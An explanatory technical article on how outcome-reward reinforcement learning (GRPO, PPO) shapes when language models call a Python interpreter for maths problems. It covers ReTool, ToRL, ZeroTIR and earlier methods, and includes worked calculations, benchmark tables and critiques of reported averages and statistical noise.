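# Reinforcement learning with code-execution tools for mathematical reasoning: how outcome rewards shape when a model calls a tool

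## How a model calls a Python interpreter and how it was taught to before 2025

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It can write out a long calculation, but it has no built-in calculator and makes arithmetic errors. Tool-integrated reasoning addresses this by having the model alternate written reasoning with short programs. A computer runs each program, and the model reads the output before continuing. In work on mathematics, the tool is nearly always a Python interpreter.

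Until 2024 developers taught models to call a Python interpreter mostly with worked examples. Since early 2025 many research groups have turned to reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts each problem several times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score usually depends only on whether the final answer is correct, not on whether each call to the interpreter was useful. The model therefore learns whether, when and how often to call the interpreter as a side effect of being rewarded for correct answers.

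### One solution, step by step

*ReTool* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) shows one of its models solving a problem from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a US contest for strong school students. The task is to find the greatest four-digit number N such that changing any one of its digits to 1 gives a number divisible by 7, then divide N by 1000 and add the quotient to the remainder.

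The model begins by restating the goal in prose. It then writes a few lines of Python between an opening tag and a closing tag. When the closing tag appears, the software around the model pauses generation, extracts the code and runs it in a sandbox, an isolated environment where faulty code can do no harm. The software appends whatever the program prints to the text, between a second pair of tags, and the model continues from there.

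In the AIME solution, the first program prints the remainders when 1000, 100, 10 and 1 are divided by 7, which are 6, 2, 3 and 1. The model then writes more prose and a second program, which tries candidate digits, starting with 9 in the thousands place and working down. This program prints N = 5694 and the sum 5 + 694 = 699. The model correctly answers 699.

An earlier version of the model, before reinforcement learning, worked on the same problem in prose alone. After a long series of hand calculations it reached N = 5624 and answered 629. The four divisions come out even for both numbers:

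| Digit changed to 1 | Starting from 5694 | Starting from 5624 |
|---|---|---|
| Thousands | 1694 = 7 × 242 | 1624 = 7 × 232 |
| Hundreds | 5194 = 7 × 742 | 5124 = 7 × 732 |
| Tens | 5614 = 7 × 802 | 5614 = 7 × 802 |
| Units | 5691 = 7 × 813 | 5621 = 7 × 803 |

Changing a digit d to 1 subtracts (d − 1) times the digit's place value. For every result to be divisible by 7, each of the four subtracted amounts must leave the same remainder as N when divided by 7. That remainder must be 3, so the thousands digit is 5, the hundreds digit is 6, and the units digit is 4. The tens digit can be 2 or 9, which differ by 7. So only 5624 and 5694 qualify, and the prose solution stopped at the smaller one. Testing 5624 would not have exposed the mistake, because it meets the condition, but a search down from the largest four-digit number finds 5694 first.

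The example shows the mechanism well, but it is weak evidence. Feng and colleagues chose it, and the two solutions come from before and after training, so the interpreter is not the only difference between them.

*ToRL* (Li, Zou and Liu, 2025) writes a solution in progress as the sequence r₁, c₁, o₁, r₂, c₂, o₂ and so on, where r is a stretch of reasoning, c is a block of code and o is the code's output. At step k, the model receives the question and everything written so far, and produces rₖ and cₖ. The interpreter runs cₖ and returns oₖ, and all three join the sequence. The AIME solution has the form r₁ c₁ o₁ r₂ c₂ o₂ r₃, with the answer in r₃. A complete attempt, including its text, code and outputs, is called a response or, in reinforcement learning, a rollout.

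When code fails, both groups feed the error message back to the model so that it can try to fix the code in the next block. In another *ReTool* example, the code calls a function that it never defines, the interpreter returns an error naming the missing function, and the model's next block includes the definition. Li and colleagues keep only the last line of each error message, because the rest is mostly irrelevant file paths. They also switched to a separate sandbox because the first interpreter they tried, though very fast, shared an environment with the training system, so one bad memory access could crash the whole run.

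If generation does not stop when a code block ends, the model can write a made-up output and continue from it, because it has seen many code blocks followed by outputs. *SimpleTIR* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) prevents this by halting the model as soon as a code block is complete and always appending the real output.

Every pause slows the work, because the processors that run the model sit idle while the sandbox runs the code. Developers therefore set a call budget, the largest number of calls that one response may contain. On a machine with eight graphics processors, Li and colleagues measured an average training step of 118 seconds with no calls allowed, 237 seconds with a budget of one call and 288 seconds with a budget of two. They made one call the default. Once a response has used up its budget, the system ignores any further code and the model has to finish in prose. Under that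 default, the second program in the AIME solution, which found 5694, would not have run. Xue and colleagues allowed five rounds of code and later ten, so the number of calls a model makes is hard to interpret without knowing its budget.

### Masking the interpreter's output

The model generates the tokens in r and c, and the interpreter produces those in o. Training makes particular tokens more or less likely in their context. If it treated all tokens alike, it would also train the model to predict the interpreter's output, which the model doesn't need to do because the interpreter supplies it.

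The standard remedy is to mask the interpreter's output. The output stays in the response for the model to read, but the training algorithm ignores it when computing the update. Xue and colleagues give each token a marker m, equal to 1 if the model wrote it and 0 if the interpreter did. The algorithm multiplies each token's contribution by m, adds up the results and divides by the number of tokens with m = 1, so a long printout does not lower the average. Li and colleagues report that masking made training much more stable, which they attribute to the model no longer memorizing specific outputs.

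In the AIME solution, the "699" that the second program printed is masked, but the "699" that the model then wrote as its answer is not. The tag that opens a code block is also unmasked. The model calls the tool by generating this tag, so training can make a call more or less likely.

### How a reward on the answer reaches the tool call

An outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer is judged correct. Feng and colleagues give 1 for an answer equivalent to the reference answer and −1 for anything else, and they deliberately left out any reward for code that runs. The model must put its answer in a marked box so that a simple program, the answer check, can extract it and compare it with the reference. Such checks accept some wrong answers and reject some right ones.

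Developers turn rewards into updates with proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO raises or lowers the probability of each token according to its advantage, an estimate of how much better or worse the reward was than expected, and limits how far one update can move the model. Developers train a second network, the value model, alongside the first to predict the expected reward.

The value model is a burden. It is typically about as large as the model in training, and it has to estimate a value for every token when the only reward arrives at the end. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a mathematical model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced an alternative that most later work on tool use has adopted: group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. It has no value model. It samples a group of responses to the same problem and uses the group's average reward as the expectation:

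*advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation*

Suppose a group of eight responses has two correct ones, with a reward of 1, and six wrong ones, with a reward of 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. Each correct response has an advantage of 0.75 ÷ 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.25 ÷ 0.433, or about −0.58. Every token the model wrote in a response gets that response's advantage. Tokens in the two correct responses become more likely, and tokens in the six wrong ones become less likely, each by a smaller step. Rewards of 1 and −1 would give the same advantages, because the formula subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation.

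A correct response therefore gets a larger advantage when correct responses are rare in its group. If one response in eight is correct, its advantage is about +2.65. If seven are correct, each gets only about +0.38, and the incorrect one gets about −2.65. If all eight are correct or all eight are incorrect, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. The training recipe in *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) therefore keeps only groups with at least one correct and one incorrect response. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) still starts from this formula for mathematics with tools.

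This calculation has no term for code, but it still affects how often the model writes code. Suppose that four of the eight responses called the interpreter and that both correct responses are among those four. The average advantage is then about +0.58 for the responses with code and −0.58 for those without, so on balance the update makes opening a code block more likely. If both correct responses had been written without code, the update would have made it less likely. The method is crude, because a pointless program in a correct response gets the same +1.73 as the step that solved the problem. It also compares only the responses in the group, so if none of the eight called the interpreter, the update provides no information about whether a call would have helped.

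### The test problems

AIME is one of two benchmarks that recur throughout this research. Its answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program can easily check them. There are two papers of 15 problems each year, so "AIME24" normally means the 30 problems of 2024, and each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points. With so few problems, luck can affect the score. Feng and colleagues run the whole set 32 times and report the average, whereas Li and colleagues take one response per problem, always choosing the most likely next token. Small differences between AIME scores obtained in these two ways deserve little weight.

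MATH500 is a sample of 500 problems from the test set of MATH, a large collection of high-school competition problems. The answers can be fractions or algebraic expressions, so the answer check has to recognize equivalent forms of an answer. Papers from before 2025 mostly report scores on the full MATH test set and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems.

### 2022: the prompt asks for a program

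The first methods involved no training. *PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) used few-shot prompting, which means placing a handful of solved examples before the new problem and letting the model continue the pattern. The solutions in the examples were Python programs with meaningful variable names. The model, OpenAI's Codex, wrote a program in the same style, and the interpreter ran it once, after the model had finished. The program's output was the final answer and was not returned to the model. Gao and colleagues noted that one could run the program piece by piece and feed the results back to the model, but they ran it all at once for simplicity.

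Even so, the method helped much more when problems contained large numbers. On GSM8K it solved 72.0% of problems, against 65.6% when the same model reasoned in prose. Gao and colleagues then replaced one number in each question with a random integer of up to seven digits. Accuracy fell to 23.1% with prose reasoning, but only to 61.2% with programs. In 16 of the 25 cases they inspected, the model's written reasoning was nearly the same for the small and the large numbers, so the errors in those cases came from the arithmetic rather than the plan.

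Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022) introduced a very similar method in the same month in *Program of Thoughts Prompting*. They explained that language models compute poorly in prose because they make arithmetic errors, cannot reliably solve complicated equations, and cannot express repetition efficiently. If each addition is right 90% of the time, a chain of 50 is right less than 1% of the time, whereas a Python program can do all 50 in a loop of a few lines. Across eight datasets of word problems and financial questions, writing programs outperformed reasoning in prose by about 12% on average.

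Chen and colleagues also tested whether a plain calculator would have done as well as programs. When a calculator corrected the equations in Codex's prose solutions, GSM8K accuracy rose only from 63.1% to 65.4%, compared with 71.6% for programs. They attribute the small gain to the rigid procedure for matching a calculator to free text, which leaves many errors uncorrected.

In both methods, the prompt made the model write code for every problem. When Chen and colleagues gave an instruction without examples, the model tended to put its reasoning into comments, which Python ignores, so they lowered the probability of the "#" sign that begins a comment. They left the model one small choice on a set of multiple-choice questions, where the examples taught it to signal whether it needed a further round of prose after the program had run. It might need one, for instance, to convert a result of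 2.05 hours into the time of day when two trains meet.

This kind of prompting depended on a strong model. With the same prompts, CodeGen, an open model with 16 billion parameters, solved at most 12.7% of GSM8K problems. Smaller open models would have to be trained to use an interpreter.

### 2023 and 2024: the model copies solutions that contain code

In 2023, hardly any solutions that alternated between reasoning and code were available for models to imitate, because published datasets held solutions in either prose or code. For *ToRA*, Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, to generate them. GPT-4 wrote some reasoning, then a program, read the output, and repeated this for up to three rounds. Gou and colleagues kept 16,000 solutions that reached the right answer, covering 98.2% of the GSM8K training questions and 83.1% of those in MATH. They trained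 the open models Llama 2 and Code Llama to reproduce the reasoning and code, but masked the program outputs, excluding them from the training loss. Masking was therefore in use before it was applied in reinforcement learning.

With equal amounts of MATH training data, Llama 2 models that interleaved prose and code beat models trained on prose alone by 29.0 percentage points and models trained on programs alone by 6.7. But the models had little to decide, because after each stretch of reasoning they either gave a final answer or wrote a program. The trained models averaged 1.02 rounds of tool use per problem, which suggests they routinely made one call regardless of the problem.

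Wang, Ren and colleagues (2023) took a similar approach in *MathCoder*. They argued that open models trailed closed ones in both coding and reasoning, and so could not learn to behave like GPT-4's code interpreter without a purpose-built dataset. They started with GPT-4's solutions to GSM8K and MATH, then had GPT-4 invent problems of intermediate difficulty and used their own first model to solve them. Because the new problems had no reference answers, they kept a solution only when three independent attempts agreed. The full dataset had 80,000 examples. Special markers separated prose, code and output, variables stayed in memory from one block to the next, and a solution could run to 32 blocks. The model was allowed more tool calls than Gou and colleagues' system, but it learned when to make them from GPT-4.

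Reinforcement learning became a final training step in 2024. DeepSeek first trained its model on 776,000 examples in prose, in code, or in a mix of the two. It then applied GRPO, which it introduced in this work, to about 144,000 questions in the prose format only, with 64 responses per question. Tool calls were therefore neither rewarded nor punished at this stage. According to *DeepSeekMath*, accuracy still rose on every benchmark, including those where the model could use Python.

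*Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a model with two modes, one for reasoning in prose and one for reasoning with Python. The data for the Python mode came from 190,000 problems with known answers and 205,000 synthetic ones. For the problems with known answers, the current best model wrote many solutions, and the team kept the ones that reached the right answer, trained on them, and repeated the process. For the synthetic problems, the team used a majority vote in place of a known answer.

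The team then applied GRPO, this time including tool use, with the interpreter's output masked. They sampled eight responses to each candidate problem and kept the 66,000 problems with two to five correct responses. The reward added the result of the answer check to the score of a reward model, a network trained to rate solutions, so it was not a pure outcome reward. Any correct response ranked above any wrong one, and the reward model's score determined the order among correct responses and among wrong ones. Li and colleagues later complained that the report gives too little detail to show how the tool fitted into the reinforcement learning.

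Users of Qwen2.5-Math chose whether the model used Python, and neither mode scored higher on every benchmark. With Python, the 7-billion-parameter model rose from 41.6% to 55.6% on OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad-level problems, and from 83.6% to 85.2% on MATH. It fell from 95.2% to 94.6% on GSM8K and from 77.1% to 76.2% on average across three Chinese tests. A model that used the interpreter only when it helped could have avoided some of these small losses.

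### The limits of imitation

Gou and colleagues saw that their dataset mostly showed one way to solve each problem, although many would work, and that a model trained on only one is inflexible on new problems. They had the trained models write 64 solutions to each training question, kept the valid ones, and had a stronger model repair some of the failures from the point where they went wrong. Adding a selection of these to the training data raised MATH accuracy by 4.0 points on average. This method is close to reinforcement learning because the model learns from its own successes, but failed solutions are dropped or repaired, and training does not make them less likely.

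More varied examples do not determine when a model should call the tool. A worked solution shows where GPT-4 wrote a program, but not whether prose would also have succeeded there or whether a much weaker model should do the same. The central criticism in *Learning Autonomous Code Integration for Math Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) is that the training data contain no correct label for the decision to use code.

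Three existing models, including GPT-4 and one from DeepSeek, solved problems with an instruction to use code, with an instruction to use prose, and with no instruction about which to use. Comparing the first two runs showed which approach worked better on each problem. Without an instruction, the models chose the better approach about half the time, little better than chance. DeepSeek's model did 11.54% worse when it chose for itself than when instructed to use code.

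AutoCode4Math builds the missing label by experiment. For each training problem, the model writes several solutions with code and several without, and their success rates show which option works better for that model. Training then pushes the model towards that option while also rewarding correct answers, and the cycle can repeat as the model improves. The resulting model picked the better approach 89.53% of the time. The method raised MATH500 accuracy from 60.4% to 71.4% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model, which had been pretrained but not yet taught to follow instructions. This gain somewhat overstates the method's benefit, because the starting figure is for the base model with no further training and no interpreter.

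Wang, Li and colleagues also tried the simpler alternatives. With imitation alone, the model learned quickly and then levelled off. Reinforcement learning after imitation brought a small further gain before progress stalled, and the model used code almost always on some problems and almost never on others. Reinforcement learning straight from the base model improved accuracy steadily, but the call rate, the share of responses that contain code, stayed below 5%. They concluded that learning tool use from scratch in this way is inherently inefficient.

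The result comes from one base model, but the arithmetic of group comparison is consistent with it. If 5% of responses contain code and the calls are spread evenly over the problems, about two-thirds of groups of eight responses contain no call, and the model can learn nothing about the tool from the outcome reward in those groups.

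## Spring 2025: rewarding only the final answer, starting from base models

In March 2025 Li and colleagues reported ToRL, whose results seem to contradict the AutoCode4Math experiments. Both groups applied reinforcement learning directly to Qwen base models. The call rate stayed below 5% in the AutoCode4Math run, but in ToRL the share of responses with code rose from 40% to 80% within 100 training steps, although the reward depended only on the final answer. A short calculation shows how such a reward can produce either outcome.

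### Why a reward for correct answers moves the call rate

Suppose the model makes a single choice at the start of each response. With probability p it calls the interpreter, and otherwise it works in text alone. Let q_c be the chance that a response with a call ends in a correct answer, and q_t the chance that a response in text does. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the expected reward is

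*J = p·q_c + (1 − p)·q_t*

The network does not store p itself. It computes a score z, which can be any number, and turns it into a probability with the sigmoid function, p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)). Training moves z in the direction that raises J. The slope of the sigmoid is p(1 − p), so

*dJ/dz = p(1 − p)(q_c − q_t)*

The sign of the last factor sets the direction of the change. Calls become more common if they make a correct answer more likely and rarer if they make one less likely. The factor's size affects only the speed, so a call that raises the success rate from 70% to 71% also becomes more common, just more slowly than one that raises it from 20% to 90%. The formula does not penalize calls, even though they slow training down.

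The factor p(1 − p) is largest, at 0.25, when the model calls the tool half the time. It falls to 0.0475 at a call rate of 5% and to about 0.01 at 1%, where the score moves 25 times more slowly than at 50% for the same gap in success. ToRL started at a call rate of 40%, near the fastest point, while the AutoCode4Math run stayed at rates where the score moves slowly. The factor also shrinks as p approaches 1, so a habit of always calling the tool is as slow to unlearn as a habit of never calling it.

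Whether training encourages calls depends on how well the model currently uses the interpreter. Early in training, a base model may write programs that crash or compute the wrong quantity. If q_c is then lower than q_t, training discourages calls, even on problems that competent code would solve. When both routes nearly always succeed or nearly always fail, q_c and q_t are almost equal, and the reward favors neither route.

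Cui, Long and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward Engineering to Data-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, measured such gaps for a model that answers questions about images and can call tools such as a zoom or a text reader. They stopped the model partway through a solution and sampled four continuations with a tool's output and four without. In 53% of cases, the output raised or lowered the success rate by at least half. When neither set of continuations had tool output, a difference that large appeared only 2.3% of the time. So the gap is often large, at least for image tools.

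### The same calculation with eight responses

GRPO has no direct access to q_c or q_t, so it has to estimate the difference from a sample. For example, a group might contain eight responses to one problem, four with code and four in text alone. If three of the code responses and one of the text responses are correct, the mean reward and standard deviation are both 0.5, so each correct response has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one has an advantage of −1.

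| | Correct (+1 each) | Wrong (−1 each) | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four responses with code | 3 | 1 | +2 |
| Four responses in text alone | 1 | 3 | −2 |

The update makes calling more likely, as the formula predicts. With p = 0.5, q_c = 0.75 and q_t = 0.25, the slope is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, here 0.5, which doubles the slope to 0.25. Averaging over the individual responses gives the same result. Each response with code changes z by 1 − p = 0.5 times its advantage, and each response in text changes it by −p = −0.5 times its advantage. These changes sum to 2, or 0.25 per response.

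A single group is weak evidence of whether code helps, though. If code made no difference and every response had a 50% chance of being correct, the four responses with code would still have at least two more correct answers than the other four in about 14% of such groups, and at least two fewer in another 14%. These chance differences average out only over many groups.

A useless call in a correct response also gets the full +1, because the advantage applies to every token the model wrote. The credit and blame would cancel out if such calls were spread evenly across correct and wrong responses, but a model may well write a checking program mainly when its reasoning has gone smoothly and it has an answer to check. Its useless calls would then appear mostly in responses that would have been correct anyway. Training makes that smooth reasoning more common, and the calls that follow it become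 more common too.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this effect for any feature of a response. They show that an update changes a feature's frequency by the covariance between the feature and the factor by which the update multiplies each response's probability. This is the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes the average of a trait. For a yes-or-no feature such as calling a tool, the covariance with a reward of 0 or 1 is p(1 − p)(q_c − q_t), the same expression as before. This covariance measures only the association between calls and correct answers, whatever its cause.

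Soubki and colleagues tested this in a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each, where some answers had a trait that didn't affect the reward. GRPO made the trait more frequent when it was more common among good answers, and rarer when it was more common among bad ones. Cui and colleagues raise the same concern about image tools. On questions where the quality of the reasoning decides the outcome, a tool call can get credit just because it appears in a successful answer.

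### Where the call rate stops

If q_c and q_t were fixed, any gap between them would eventually drive the call rate to 0% or 100%, but in practice training improves both. *PRIOR* (Hu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analyzes an idealized version of training that steadily shifts probability from wrong responses to correct ones. In this model, the call rate I changes at the rate I(1 − I)(C − D), where C and D are the current success rates with and without tools. Both success rates climb towards 100%, so the gap between them closes and the call rate levels off.

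This idealized training never changes how common correct responses are relative to one another. The call rate on a problem therefore ends at the share of the initial model's correct responses that contain a call. In the group of eight, three of the four correct responses contain code, so the call rate would rise from 50% to 75% and stop there.

Hu and colleagues also ran real training, on questions about images, with a zoom tool and a Python interpreter. They first taught copies of one model from different sets of worked examples, then trained each copy with 32 updates of GRPO, rewarding only correct answers. One copy had seen examples with a single tool call. Before reinforcement learning, access to the tools barely changed its accuracy (−0.3 points). During reinforcement learning, its call rate rose from 68% to 75%. Another copy had seen examples with four or more calls, and at first it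 used the tools so badly that access to them lowered its accuracy by 20 points. Its call rate fell from 51% to 5% during reinforcement learning. The two copies finished with similar accuracy, 67.7% and 66.2%.

The formula predicts the collapse in the second copy if calls do harm. The rise in the first is harder to attribute to useful calls, because access to the tools still made almost no difference to its overall accuracy after training (+0.02 points). Helpful and harmful calls may have offset each other, or some calls may have become more common just because they appeared in correct responses.

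### ToRL: one call, and a reward for the answer

Li and colleagues started from the base versions of Qwen2.5-Math, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. They collected competition problems from three public datasets and removed proofs and anything else without a clearly checkable answer, which left 75,149. They selected 28,740 of these, balanced by difficulty, using a method they had developed earlier. The model wrote 16 responses to each problem and could call the code tool once in each response. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one −1. They left out the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, to encourage exploration.

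When training began, 40% of the models' responses contained code. This is partly because the prompt asked them to combine reasoning with programs and Qwen base models already tended to write code.

The share that rose to 80% includes every response containing code, whether or not the interpreter ran it, so Li and colleagues also tracked the quality of the code. A growing share of the executed programs ran without errors, and this share was higher in correct responses than in wrong ones. More of the code also came before the final answer, rather than after it as a check. The reward did not directly depend on whether the code ran without errors or where it appeared in the response.

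These trends suggest that training did more than select among things the base model could already do. In the idealized account of Hu and colleagues, the share of responses with code can rise from 40% to 80% on a given problem only if those responses are correct six times as often as the others at the start. That gap is plausible for a few calculation-heavy problems but not for most of a large dataset. More likely, the model learned to write better programs, and what it learned on one problem carried over to others. The link between working code and correct answers is weaker evidence than it looks, because easy problems tend to produce both.

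In one of their examples, a tool call changes the model's answer. Three people share twelve balls numbered 1 to 12 so that their totals are equal, and the question asks for three of the balls that one person took. The model first reasoned in prose and arrived at 2, 10 and 13, although there is no ball 13. It then wrote a program to verify the solution. The program printed 3, 10 and 12, and the model adopted those numbers.

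The table compares the two ToRL models with others built on the same base models. SimpleRL-Zero was also trained with reinforcement learning, but without a tool. AMC23 is a set of problems from another US school contest. The last column gives the recalculated mean of the five scores.

| Model | Python | AIME24 | AIME25 | MATH500 | OlympiadBench | AMC23 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | yes | 13.3 | 13.3 | 73.8 | 41.3 | 55.0 | 39.3 |
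| ToRL-1.5B | yes | 26.7 | 26.7 | 77.8 | 44.0 | 67.5 | 48.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | yes | 26.7 | 16.7 | 78.8 | 45.0 | 70.0 | 47.4 |
| SimpleRL-Zero (7B) | no | 33.3 | 6.7 | 77.2 | 37.6 | 62.5 | 43.5 |
| ToRL-7B | yes | 43.3 | 30.0 | 82.2 | 49.9 | 75.0 | 56.1 |

Two of the means differ from the published ones. Li and colleagues give ToRL-7B a mean of 62.1 and a lead of 14.7 points over the instruct model with Python, but its five scores average 56.1, which reduces the lead to 8.7 points. For the smaller instruct model they give 41.3, but the scores average 39.3, and this error makes their own 1.5B model look weaker by comparison. Li and colleagues had posted no correction by January 2026, when the paper's public record listed only the original version of 30 March 2025.

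The fairest test of the interpreter is the comparison with ToRL's own control, the same base model trained by reinforcement learning without a tool. ToRL-7B scored 14 points higher than the control on AIME24, or about four more problems out of 30.

Raising the limit from one tool call to two increased the 1.5B model's average accuracy by about 2 points, but made each training step about a fifth longer. Li and colleagues also tried penalizing code that fails, which brought no improvement.

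### ZeroTIR: general base models and budgets of up to 20 calls

In *Agent RL Scaling Law* (2025), researchers at Fudan University, the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu and East China Normal University object that ToRL started from base models already specialized in mathematics. They argue that starting with a model that already has tool skills hides how those skills develop. They trained their own method, ZeroTIR, on the general Qwen2.5 base models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, and varied the limit on tool calls from 0 to 20.

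They used two training algorithms, PPO and Reinforce++. Like GRPO, Reinforce++ has no value model. The derivation above holds for both algorithms, since it requires only a reward for the answer and an update that raises the expected reward. At 7 billion parameters, the two reached similar accuracy, Reinforce++ in about 400 steps and PPO in more than 700.

The researchers also discarded groups in which more than 80% or fewer than 20% of the responses were correct. With 16 responses per problem, this leaves groups with between 4 and 12 correct. This filtering removes most problems where text and code both succeed or both fail, so training concentrates on problems where a tool call can make a difference.

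Training and test budgets varied. The scores below are averages over seven sets of contest problems, recalculated from the individual results. For the two 7B models trained with Reinforce++, the published averages are 1.3 and 1.0 points higher than the recalculated ones. Both problem collections, ORZ-57k and DeepMath, are public.

| Model | Algorithm, training problems | Budget in training | Budget in testing | Average score | "Code ratio" |
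|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | PPO, ORZ-57k | 0 | 0 | 10.6 | 0 |
| 1.5B | PPO, ORZ-57k | 2 | 2 | 10.3 | 0.07 |
| 1.5B | PPO, ORZ-57k | 4 | 4 | 16.3 | 2.16 |
| 1.5B | PPO, ORZ-57k | 20 | 20 | 17.2 | 4.09 |
| 7B | PPO, ORZ-57k | 0 | 4 | 22.7 | 0.14 |
| 7B | PPO, ORZ-57k | 20 | 20 | 31.0 | 3.49 |
| 7B | Reinforce++, DeepMath | 2 | 2 | 28.3 | 1.71 |
| 7B | Reinforce++, DeepMath | 4 | 4 | 31.1 | 2.47 |
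| 32B | Reinforce++, DeepMath | 2 | 2 | 34.2 | 1.69 |
| 32B | Reinforce++, DeepMath | 4 | 4 | 38.3 | 1.86 |

With a budget of two calls, the smallest model wrote almost no code and scored no better than with a budget of zero. With a budget of four, it used code heavily and gained 6 points. The larger budget may have helped by letting the model recover from a failed program. But each setting was run only once, and the model may by chance have got stuck at a low call rate in one run but not the other.

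At 32 billion parameters, the benefit from the interpreter is smaller and less certain. A model of the same size that other researchers trained on ORZ-57k without tools averaged 35.9, which is above the ZeroTIR model with two calls and 2.4 points below the one with four.

### The early dip in code use

In ToRL, the call rate rose from the start. In the ZeroTIR runs with a tool, the share of responses with code first fell and then rose. The researchers attribute the fall to the model's early difficulty in producing code. This fits the derivation, since q_c is below q_t while a general base model writes poor programs, and calls therefore become less frequent. A base model specialized in mathematics may skip this phase because its first programs are already good enough.

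Code can improve while calls become rarer, because among the responses that call the tool, those with working programs still get higher advantages. But the recovery in the call rate needs a further explanation. In the idealized model of Hu and colleagues, both success rates follow the same growth curve, so whichever starts lower stays lower, and a call rate that starts to fall on a problem would never recover.

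Calls come back only if success with code grows faster than success in text. This is plausible, because a model that learns to print its result or import the right library can apply that to every problem, while a better argument about one geometry problem helps with few others. The recovery also has to happen before calls become too rare to learn from. For the 1.5B model with a budget of two, it may have come too late or not at all.

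### Mostly one call

Even with a generous budget, the models mostly settled on a single call. *Agent RL Scaling Law* reports that over 90% of the correct responses that used code ran exactly one program. The researchers suspect that early attempts at several calls earned poor rewards because the code was bad, so training converged on one effective call. The derivation also suggests that once a first program has produced the answer, a second can add little to the chance of success, so a reward on the answer barely reinforces the second call. Models that need several calls face additional difficulties in training.

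ToRL cannot confirm the pattern, because its default budget allowed only one call. *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a parallel result with image tools. A model rewarded only for accuracy stayed near one call per question, while a model first trained with rewards for tool use made three to five calls, even after those rewards ended.

The 90% figure does not fit well with the rest of the ZeroTIR results. The training curves show an average of one to two calls per response, but the "code ratio" in the table above goes as high as 4.09. The paper does not define this ratio. It cannot be the number of programs the interpreter ran, because one 7B model with a budget of two calls has a ratio of 3.69. It may include code that the model wrote after using up its budget. Wrong responses may also contain many more programs than correct ones.

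The budget experiments support this. The researchers trained models with budgets of 2, 4 and 8 calls and tested each with 1 to 16 calls, averaging over 32 attempts per problem. With 16 calls available, the model trained with 8 calls beat the one trained with 2 by more than 10 points on AIME, but with only one call available it could be slightly worse. If nine in ten of its correct answers needed only one program, limiting it to one call would lose about a tenth of its correct answers, or 5 points for a model that solves half the problems. The loss appears to be at least twice that. So the single-call pattern probably holds for most runs or most problems, but not for a model with a large budget on the hardest problems.

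### Thirty problems, one attempt each

ToRL's main score on AIME24, 43.3%, is 13 correct answers out of 30. Li and colleagues obtained it with greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at each step. *Agent RL Scaling Law* uses the same procedure for its main comparisons. Running the same model again gives the same answers, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny change in the model can reverse their order and may change everything that follows. A few more training steps can therefore change whether the model solves a problem without any real change in its ability.

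The small number of problems adds a second source of error. If we treat the 30 problems as a random sample of similar ones, the standard error of a score is √(s(1 − s) ÷ 30), where s is the share correct. For a score of 13 out of 30, the standard error is 9 percentage points, so the 95% range runs from about 26% to 61%. For a score of 82% on MATH500, which has 500 problems, it is only 1.7 points.

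Comparing two models on the same problems removes some of this noise, but not enough. ToRL's 14-point lead over its control is about four problems. In the most favorable case, ToRL solved four problems that the control missed, and the two agreed on all the others. Even then, if the models were equally good, the same model would solve all four one time in eight by chance. The paper's training curves average over 16 steps, which reduces the noise from any single checkpoint, but every checkpoint is tested on the same 30 problems.

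*Agent RL Scaling Law* reports that its 7B ZeroTIR model averages 52.3% on AIME24, AIME25 and MATH500, which it calls slightly higher than ToRL's 51.8%, but this difference means little. The ZeroTIR model solved two more problems than ToRL on AIME24, one fewer on AIME25 and ten fewer on MATH500, for a total of 424 of the 560 problems against ToRL's 433. Its average is higher only because each AIME problem counts almost 17 times as much as a MATH500 problem.

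Averaging over many sampled attempts gives steadier scores, and the ZeroTIR paper reports such averages for a few models. One of them, apparently the 32B model with a budget of two in training and four in testing, averaged 42% on AIME24 over 32 attempts, compared with a greedy score of 50%. The two figures may come from different training steps, but the eight-point gap is as large as many of the effects researchers hope to detect. Averaging over attempts does not reduce the uncertainty that comes from testing on so few problems.

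The interpreter's overall benefit appears on OlympiadBench as well as AIME. On OlympiadBench, which has several hundred problems, ToRL-7B scored 49.9% and SimpleRL-Zero 37.6%. That gap is far too large for chance, although the two models also learned from different problems. The evidence is much weaker for finer distinctions, such as a budget of two against four.

### Is there a scaling law?

The abstract of *Agent RL Scaling Law* states that code use, response length and accuracy "scale predictably" with training. Researchers normally use "scaling law" for a formula fitted to measurements, such as one that gives a model's error as a power of the computing used to train it. They can use the formula to predict the result of a larger run. *Agent RL Scaling Law* fits no formula and predicts no new run, and its conclusion leaves the mathematical form of the relationship to future work. The version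 presented at the NeurIPS conference, *Agentic RL Scaling Law*, makes the same claim.

Their results do not follow a simple curve either. Code use falls before it rises, and the 1.5B model's average score is 10.6, 10.3, 16.3 and 17.2 with budgets of 0, 2, 4 and 20 calls, which looks more like a step than a steady slope. The 32B model trained with a budget of four calls scored 39.3 when allowed two calls in the test and 38.3 when allowed four, although the researchers describe the relation between budget and accuracy as strongly monotonic, meaning that more calls always help. That drop is well within the noise, and so are several of the increases.

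The correlation between code use and accuracy is weak evidence that using code improves accuracy. Two quantities that both rise during training will correlate even if neither affects the other, and reinforcement learning raises accuracy without any tool.

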